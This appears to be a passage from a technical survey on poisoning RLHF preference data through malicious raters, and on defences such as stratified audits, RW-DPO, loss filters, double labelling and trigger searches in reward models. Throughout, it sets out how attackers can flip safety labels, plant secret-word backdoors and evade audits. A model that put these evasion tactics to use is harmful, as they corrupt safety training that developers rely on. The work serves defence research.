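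The usual remedy is to estimate several reliabilities for each source. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), which reviews methods for combining conflicting information, describes ways to do this. A developer can group items into sets and estimate a source's reliability on each set, treat one source as several according to the kind of fact it supplies, or use a statistical model that learns topics and reliabilities together.

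Applied to raters, this would mean giving each one a separate weight for safety, estimated from far fewer labels. MultiPref has an average of about 184 labels per rater, and 5% of that is about nine. Huang and colleagues found that MultiPref raters with reliability scores below 0.4 mostly scored that low because they had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. Separate weights for every topic would put many honest raters in the same position. A developer could steady the estimates by pulling them towards each rater's overall score, but that would again let trust earned on ordinary comparisons count towards safety.

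### The case for checking safety separately

A developer can address much of this problem by calculating agreement on safety comparisons separately (stratified agreement). OpenAI's entry test for InstructGPT did something similar by scoring candidates' flags for sensitive content separately from their rankings. In a project that collected only safety judgments, raters would have no ordinary comparisons to dilute their errors. BeaverTails came close because it used provocative prompts throughout, but its raters also ranked the answers for helpfulness, so a developer would still have to calculate agreement on harmlessness separately, as its researchers did.

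Stratified audits can also be small. Suppose a developer checks five safety comparisons from each rater and flags anyone with three or more disagreements. If honest raters agree 95% of the time, this check flags an honest rater about once in 900 audits and catches a rater who reverses every safety label 99.9% of the time. The random audit of 100 labels would usually have contained enough evidence to catch such a rater if the developer had counted the five safety comparisons separately.

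A careful attacker would reverse only some safety labels. A rater who flips one in five still has 77% agreement on safety. The developer needs about 33 safety comparisons to have a 90% chance of catching this rater while flagging about 2% of honest raters. That is still a small audit if the developer selects safety comparisons directly, but a random audit would need about 660 labels to include that many.

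The attacker can also choose a narrower target, such as one of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails. If safety comparisons were spread evenly over the categories, reversing every label in one would lower safety agreement by 6.4 points and pooled agreement by 0.3. To detect this, the developer would have to check agreement within each category, and an attacker could still pick a target that cuts across them.

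OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness when they labelled the training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A rater who chose a helpful but harmful answer for the training data might have been following instructions, so an auditor could not treat every such choice as an error.

### How often honest raters disagree about harm

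The small audits above work because honest raters in the example agree about safety 95% of the time. Most published figures are much lower. Raters in the early BeaverTails audits agreed only 60–70% of the time, even though all of them had passed an entry test with a 90% pass mark. Ji and colleagues trace many of the disagreements to how far an answer's correctness should affect its harmlessness and how a model should discuss subjects such as gun control and marijuana legalization. The disagreements made a large portion of the early rankings unusable.

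Splitting the task in two raised agreement by about 15%, but raters still agreed with one another on only 60.9% of the final harmlessness comparisons. The next table shows roughly how many safety comparisons per rater a developer would have to check to have a 90% chance of catching a malicious rater, while flagging about 2% of honest raters. It assumes that all honest raters have the same agreement rate.

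| Agreement among honest raters | Rater reverses every safety label | Rater reverses one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (the example above) | 2 | 33 |
| 82% (safe-or-unsafe labels in BeaverTails) | 6 | About 120 |
| 61% (harmlessness comparisons in BeaverTails) | About 60 | About 1,400 |

The largest number is seven times the total number of safety comparisons the prolific rater would label. A developer can avoid part of the problem by checking only comparisons on which several researchers already agree. This audit would catch flipped labels in clear cases but miss them in disputed comparisons, which usually teach a model less about harm.

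This defence works less well where the stakes are high and experts disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the answers. Although the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes aligning their standards, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.30 on the eight scales, where values below 0.40 count as poor. They disagreed more about answers that might support suicidal thoughts than about answers concerning ADHD.

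One psychiatrist gave 2 out of 5 to 92% of all the answers on a scale that measured how clearly an answer stated the AI's limits. The psychiatrist explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Applying this strict standard to every answer led the psychiatrist to give a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases where a colleague gave 4. An auditor who saw only that last figure might suspect deliberate reversal. If the three psychiatrists had chosen the better of two answers instead, they might have agreed more often.

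Honest raters can also disagree about particular topics. *DisaBench* (2026) studied harms to disabled people. When its raters judged whether answers were harmful, their average kappa was 0.31, and it was 0.09 for answers that expressed pity. When they judged prompts, each rater gave the highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own experience of disability. A topic-by-topic audit could therefore flag these raters because of the experience that made them worth consulting.

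Raters seem especially likely to disagree about disguised requests. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and matched the original safe-or-harmful label 72.5% of the time. They changed 18.7% of the safe labels to harmful on adversarial prompts, which hide a harmful request behind innocent wording, compared with 7.0% on other prompts.

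Using an AI judge instead of human peers does not provide an undisputed reference either. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), five language models labeled BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons, and any two of them disagreed on 10–20% of the answers. In the audit of 1,050 pairs described earlier, an AI judge marked 163 as harmful, while one person marked 161 and the other 103. The choice of judge would therefore have decided which person looked unreliable.

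### What happens when a developer removes the outliers

Removing raters based on a safety audit can change the standard that the audit uses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined ratings from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

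The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. If most raters in a pool are inconsistent and permissive, a careful rater who recognises more harm would have a low agreement rate, and an agreement cutoff might remove that careful rater.

PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts that people often disagree about, so the 18.6% figure is probably higher than it would be for typical safety data. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model. But *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports a similar danger on subjective tasks, where filtering out suspected spammers distorted the distribution of labels.

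In PluriHarms, less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average score), and it was unusual for a rater to be both consistent and permissive. A malicious rater who follows a fixed rule in favour of harmful answers would be both, which might help an auditor find them. Nobody has tested whether this would separate malicious raters from honest, permissive ones, and the result comes from scores for prompts, not comparisons of answers.

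### Experiments that corrupt one topic

Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, measured how flipping labels on a single topic affects a reward model. Their attacker is whoever controls the software platform on which a developer runs RLHF, not a rater, and can therefore see the entire dataset and change it after the raters have finished. Agreement checks on raters would not detect this, because the raters' own labels are honest.

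The platform used a classifier to find comparisons that contained hate speech, then swapped the winner and the loser in some or all of them. The researchers trained two small reward models on 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data, a quarter of which contained hate speech. The table shows the models' accuracy on Anthropic's test data.

| Hate-speech comparisons flipped | Share of the dataset | DistilBERT | GPT-2 (small) |
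|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% (about 390) | 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% (about 770) | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% (about 1,160) | 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% (about 1,550) | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Reversing a quarter of all the labels lowered accuracy by only 6.7 points for one model and 3.3 for the other. If a quarter of the test comparisons also contained hate speech, a model that reversed all its judgments on them would have scored about 58%. By that estimate, DistilBERT reversed nearly all of those judgments and GPT-2 reversed fewer than half. The poisoned models also tended to score a separate set of texts related to hate speech higher than the clean models did.

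Dilution can therefore hide the damage in tests of the reward model as well as in the raters' agreement rates. If hate speech had made up 5% of the training and test data, a complete reversal on that topic would have lowered DistilBERT's overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, which a developer could easily mistake for normal variation between training runs.

Entezami and Naseh then used the reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2 with PPO. Flipping a quarter of the hate-speech comparisons was enough to shift the scores that a clean reward model gave to the trained models' answers, although the pattern differed between models. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and no people evaluated the answers.

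A single rater would find this attack hard to replicate. A rater who labelled a random 4% of the dataset would have had about 62 comparisons containing hate speech. Even the smallest attack in the table would have required about six such raters, each flipping the label on every hate speech comparison they had.

No published experiment appears to have tested a rater who labels ordinary comparisons honestly, flips only the safety ones, and then faces an agreement check. Yang and colleagues note that work on making preference training robust has mostly assumed random errors, rather than an attacker who chooses which comparisons to corrupt. Tahmasebian and colleagues ran a similar targeted attack on crowdsourcing methods, but malicious workers made up at least a tenth of the workforce, and the experiment didn't include a reward model.

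Oesterling and colleagues came closest to testing whether an auditor could recognise such a rater. They used GPT-4o to simulate two raters, telling one to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe. For each rater, they trained a simple model to predict the safe-or-unsafe labels from the concepts in a text, such as ammunition. Neither model relied on concepts related to the topic its rater had been told to treat as safe. Comparing the two models revealed both planted biases from the labels alone.

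This was an easy case. Both raters openly excused an entire topic, all the texts came from a category about drugs and weapons, and the labels were for single answers. The researchers also applied the method to 123 human raters, who had all labelled the same 350 conversations. By contrast, a rater on a mixed project might have only a handful of safety labels, and few of them would be on comparisons that other people had also seen.

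The patterns the researchers found among the human raters had innocent explanations. Some people had judged the user's message along with the AI's answer, although the task was to judge only the answer. Others thought that changing the subject was not an adequate response to a harmful message. An auditor could use the same method to find raters who depart from their peers on one topic, but would still have to work out whether each one had misunderstood the task, sincerely disagreed or lied.

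## Whether corrupted comparisons can be found one by one

An agreement check needs many labels from one person before it can flag them. A developer could instead examine each comparison separately and delete or correct labels that look wrong, whoever supplied them. This works even when only one person has labelled each comparison. Developers usually check labels against the trained model itself, and treat a label as suspicious if the model scores the recorded winner below the recorded loser.

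### A weight for each comparison

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026) describes a version of DPO, called RW-DPO, that gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1. If the model in training gives the recorded label a probability q, RW-DPO replaces q in the loss with

w · q + (1 − w) · (1 − q).

This is the Crowd-BT formula with one weight per comparison instead of one per rater, so a weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 cancels the label and 0 reverses it. The method works as follows:

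1. Train for a while with ordinary DPO, keeping every weight at 1.
2. Calculate the margin between the recorded winner and loser, and divide it by the typical spread of margins in the dataset.
3. Keep the weight at 1 if the recorded winner is ahead, or behind by less than a cutoff. Otherwise reduce the weight, and reduce it more if the winner is further behind.
4. Continue training with the new weights, and repeat.

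A penalty on low weights stops the method from discounting every label that is hard to fit. The penalty levels off, so a strong enough contradiction can still reduce a weight to 0.

Two older methods, rDPO and ROPO, are more limited. rDPO assumes one flip rate for the entire dataset and corrects the loss for it. With 0.2% of labels flipped, the correction would hardly change training, even if those flips made up most of the labels on one topic. ROPO weights comparisons individually, but it can only discard a flipped label and cannot reverse it.

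### What a single label can reveal

No method can be sure about a close comparison, because honest raters often choose the less popular answer. The RW-DPO paper works out the limit. Suppose the true margin d is known, and a label is equally likely to be honest or the reverse of what the rater honestly preferred. An honest label names the higher-scoring answer with probability σ(|d|), and a flipped one names it with probability 1 − σ(|d|). The best rule is to call a label flipped whenever it names the lower-scoring answer, and this rule is wrong with probability

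1 / (1 + e^|d|).

Flipped labels are much rarer than honest ones in a real dataset. The last column of the table therefore gives the chance that a label marking the lower-scoring answer as better was flipped, if 1% of all labels are flipped.

| True margin | Smallest possible error, equal odds | Chance that a suspicious label is a flip, if 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 27% | 2.7% |
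| 2.2 | 10% | 8% |
| 3 | 5% | 17% |

Even at a margin of 3, about five in six suspicious labels would be honest. To find every flip without mistakes, a developer needs margins of roughly the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 100,000 comparisons that is 11.5, a margin at which an honest rater would pick the worse answer about once in 100,000 times. Few questions about writing quality or tone have margins that large.

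The flips that lower a rater's agreement least, those on near-ties, are therefore also the hardest to find individually. More comparisons of the same kind would help a developer estimate d, but once d is known, only more labels on the same comparison can reduce the error.

### A test with randomly flipped labels

The RW-DPO paper tests the method by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random. The table shows how often a separate reward model preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels, so 50% means the two models are equally good.

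| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO, given the true flip rate | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | – | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, another recent method that adjusts individual comparisons, both did well at every flip rate. The test did not include ROPO. RW-DPO beat standard DPO even with no flipped comparisons, so some of its gain probably comes from ignoring ordinary noise.

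RW-DPO was much less successful at identifying the flips. It reduced the weight of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others. With the settings used in this test, no weight could fall below 0.54, so it never reversed a label. In simulations where the flips were all on clear-cut comparisons (a margin of at least 3.5), it flagged 95% of the flips and only 0.8% of the other labels, but real language models seem to produce much less informative margins.

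These rates would help little against one rater. If 500 of 100,000 labels were flipped, RW-DPO would flag about 150 of them along with some 11,000 honest labels. A developer who checked the flagged comparisons would find about one flipped label in every 70.

The flags may be more useful when a developer counts them by rater. The prolific rater from earlier sections, with 200 flips among 4,000 labels, would have about 480 flagged labels, compared with about 440 for an honest rater. That difference of about two standard deviations could justify a closer look, but honest raters with unusual tastes would also have high counts.

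### Deleting the labels with the highest loss

A simpler approach is to train a reward model, delete the comparisons with the highest loss and train again. Wang and colleagues tried this against RankPoison, their attack that makes answers longer. They deleted 5% of the comparisons, the same share the attack had corrupted.

| | Clean data | RankPoison | RankPoison with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
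| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 85.6 | 76.8 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | – | 73.1% | 65.3% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.92% | 68.95% | 69.93% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 9.9% | 12.0% |

About 60% of the added length remained, and the share of harmful answers rose. The reward model's accuracy on safety returned to its clean level, so an auditor who checked only that figure would have concluded that the filter had worked.

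The filter probably failed because RankPoison flips comparisons between answers with nearly equal scores. Flipping a comparison with a margin of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.91, not far above the 0.69 of an exact tie. When an honest rater picks the worse answer at a margin of 3, the loss is 3.05. A filter that removes the highest-loss comparisons first therefore deletes honest mistakes and minority opinions on clear cases before it reaches most of the flips. The model may have been learning about unusual harms from some of the deleted labels, which could explain the increase in harmful answers, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

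The attack that promotes a single answer also survived filtering. Wu and colleagues flipped 0.3% of a safety dataset, then tried three defences:

- a loss filter that knew how many labels were flipped and deleted one and a half times that number
- a filter for comparisons whose text looked statistically unusual
- ALIBI, a training method that adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it

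None of the defenses had a significant effect. ALIBI did better on product recommendations, where it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% when a tenth of the labels were flipped.

Results from image generation are similar. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors based on reward scores on poisoned comparisons of generated images. When set to flag 5% of clean pairs, the best detector caught 8.6% of the poisoned ones, compared with the 5% that random guessing would have caught.

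### Why a trigger may hide its own labels

RW-DPO and the loss filter both look for labels that disagree with the model's predictions. If every comparison with a secret trigger word is corrupted, the model can learn that the word reverses the usual preference. The corrupted labels then match its predictions, so RW-DPO leaves their weights at 1 and the loss filter keeps them. This is an inference, since neither paper tests its method against a trigger word.

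Rando and Tramèr's secret-word experiment gives some idea of how quickly the evidence could disappear. On prompts containing the secret word, the attacker would reverse people's original choices, so the 7B reward model's accuracy on those prompts is also the share of the attacker's labels that would differ from the model's predictions.

| Corrupted comparisons in training | Honest labels contradicted, clean prompts | Attacker's labels contradicted, triggered prompts |
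|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 73% |
| 0.5% | 26% | 43% |
| 5% | 26% | 28% |
| 10% | 26% | 27% |

Judging by the test comparisons, the attacker's labels would have looked almost as normal as honest ones at a corruption rate of 5%, the rate at which the backdoor first appeared in the policy. They would probably have looked even more normal on the training comparisons, which the model had already seen.

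In the BenchDoor experiment by Wu and colleagues, DPO trained both models to favour the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned pairs. Any pair on which a model switched to favouring the attacker's answer must have ended with a positive DPO margin, so at the end of training RW-DPO's rule would have left at least 92% of the poisoned pairs at full weight for one model and at least 98% for the other.

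Checking the labels earlier in training might work better. RW-DPO began adjusting weights after 7% of the training updates, when a model might have learned which answers are harmful but not yet what the trigger means. The corrupted labels would then still look wrong, and reducing their weights could stop the model from learning the trigger. But if the model learned the trigger first, the corrupted labels would look correct and RW-DPO would not reduce their weights.

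A consistent attack could mislead RW-DPO even without a trigger. The method's theoretical guarantees require the first round of ordinary DPO to move the model in roughly the right direction. The paper gives a counterexample in which an attacker flips exactly the labels where a second set of preferences differs from the true one. The resulting labels fit the second set perfectly, so DPO moves the model towards it and RW-DPO keeps it there. A rater who always favours one kind of answer is closer to this case than to the random flips in the language-model test.

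### Checking labels with a model that has not seen them

The first row of the table above shows that a reward model trained on clean data would contradict 73% of the attacker's labels. A developer could therefore check each label against a model that was not trained on it to look for corrupted ones.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this idea on images. They used an attack called FLIP, which changes the labels on 3% of a set of 50,000 photographs but not the photographs themselves. Adding a trigger pattern to a photograph later makes the trained model mistake one class for another, such as a dog for a cat. They checked whether each photograph's label matched those of similar photographs, varying only the model that judged similarity.

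When the check used the poisoned model, it ranked a flipped label as more suspicious than a correct one only 55% of the time on the dog-to-cat attack, where guessing would give 50%. When it used DINOv2, a public image model trained without the labels, it did so 97% of the time. To catch 90% of the flips, a loss filter would have deleted 29,393 correctly labelled photographs, while the best check with DINOv2 would have deleted 2,082.

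After the model was retrained on the photographs this check kept, the attack worked 24% of the time, down from 95%. Retraining almost eliminated the attack in an easier case, where the attacker wanted the model to mistake trucks for deer. But when an attacker knew about the check and chose flips to avoid it, the check found only 1.4% of them. Many comparisons of AI answers also have no correct label, unlike photographs.

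For preference data, a developer could divide the raters into ten groups and judge each group's labels with a reward model trained on the other nine. This takes ten training runs. If accomplices were spread across the groups, each model could still learn the trigger from the accomplices in the nine groups it was trained on.

Individual corrupted comparisons would remain hard to find. If 212 comparisons in Rando and Tramèr's dataset were corrupted, a clean model would contradict about 155 of them, but also more than 11,000 honest labels. The developer could also group comparisons by the words in their prompts. The model would contradict about 22 labels among 30 prompts containing the secret word, compared with about eight among 30 prompts containing an ordinary word. None of the experiments described here tried this, but a developer could do it without knowing the secret word or collecting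 second labels.

### Changing how the labels are collected

A developer can also limit the damage from one person's flipped labels by changing how comparisons are collected. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, though they did not test it. Honest raters would then label the attacker's prompts containing the secret word correctly, which would counteract the trigger, unless accomplices labelled them instead. If ten of 40 raters were malicious and the developer assigned each prompt at random to one of the other raters, the attacker's nine accomplices would label only about 23% of the attacker's prompts.

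The main drawback of having one person write the prompts and another rank the replies is inconvenience. In Anthropic's early data collection, the same worker chose a reply and continued the conversation, so splitting the job would require a second person to read each conversation before ranking the replies. Splitting the job also would not stop a rater from favouring longer answers or from using a trigger that already appears in other people's prompts.

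Random assignment prevents raters from choosing the topics they want to corrupt, though it does not identify any flipped comparisons. It keeps one rater's share of a topic close to their share of the whole dataset. For a topic with only five comparisons, a rater who does 4% of the work has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of receiving three or more. This conclusion comes from arithmetic rather than an experiment. Random assignment also sends some comparisons to raters without the right language or expertise, and disturbing material to raters who may not have agreed to see it. A developer can avoid much of this by assigning work at random within a qualified group, if the group is large enough.

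Having a second person label every safety comparison offers more direct protection. Suppose 5,000 of a dataset's 100,000 comparisons are about safety, and the developer discards any of those 5,000 on which the two raters disagree. Banerjee and colleagues estimated a cost of $1.30 per comparison, so the extra labels would cost $6,500, or 5% of the original budget. The next table shows what would happen to 200 flipped safety labels if every second rater were honest.

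| Agreement between honest raters | Flips that remain | Honest comparisons discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 5 | About 240 |
| 61% (harmlessness comparisons in BeaverTails) | About 53 | About 1,900 |

The main drawback may therefore be lost data, especially where people disagree about harm. The flipped labels that remain would mostly be on close comparisons, which teach a model little about harm. The second labels would also provide data for separate safety audits of each rater.

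This should work against a secret word too, as long as the developer recognises the attacker's prompts as safety comparisons. At the lower agreement rate, an attacker would need about 800 corrupted comparisons for 212 to remain. In their paper on promoting a single answer, Wu and colleagues recommend using many raters with small workloads and taking a majority vote on every comparison, but they did not test either measure against their attack.

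An AI labeler is much cheaper. At one or two cents per comparison, it could check all 100,000 for $1,000 to $2,000. The developer could then pay for a second human label only where the AI disagreed with the first. If the AI disagreed with 15% of the honest safety labels, about 700 of them would need a second human label, which would cost roughly $900.

An AI judge would catch a flipped label only if it judged the comparison correctly. A malicious rater could test flips on a similar model first and submit only those it accepted. An AI judge that favours long answers might also approve the flips of a rater trying to make a model wordier. AI judges disagree with one another about safety, and the poisoning experiments described here did not test them as a check on malicious raters.

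### Searching a trained reward model for triggers

If corrupted labels get through, a developer can still search the reward model for a trigger before using it to train a policy. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined one of Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models, trained with 10% of its data corrupted. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, and trained a classifier on those features to recognise comparisons that contained the trigger. This classifier was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 54.3% for one that used the model's raw activity.

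Suppressing the features that the trigger activated restored the correct order in 95.1% of the comparisons the trigger had reversed, while 95.6% of the clean comparisons stayed correct. However, both the classifier and the repair relied on examples of the known trigger. The results show that the backdoor leaves a recognisable trace, but not that a developer could find it without knowing what to look for.

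*ToxScreen* (2026) sets the harder task of recovering an unknown trigger. It provides about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and scores each search method on whether it finds the planted trigger. The method can use the model but not its training data or a clean version for comparison. Success on these language models would not guarantee success on a reward model. *SAFER* (2025) comes closer to the developer's problem by using features inside a reward model to find questionable preference labels. It also observes that most poisoning research demonstrates attacks without exploring how to detect or correct them.

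A developer who collected the data has an easier search than the one in ToxScreen, because the trigger word must appear somewhere in the training prompts. The developer could add each word from those prompts in turn to the same 100 test comparisons and measure the reward model's accuracy. Even with 0.5% of the data corrupted, the trigger word would lower accuracy by nearly seven standard errors. Testing 10,000 words would mean scoring 2 million answers, which would cost little compared with collecting the labels.

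This calculation has not been tried on a real reward model. Some harmless words would also lower accuracy because they change the prompt's meaning. The search would find a strange word more easily than a long phrase. It could miss a trigger that is an idea instead of a word, such as the topic of AI in the BenchDoor experiment, because a developer cannot add a topic to an unrelated prompt without changing the question.
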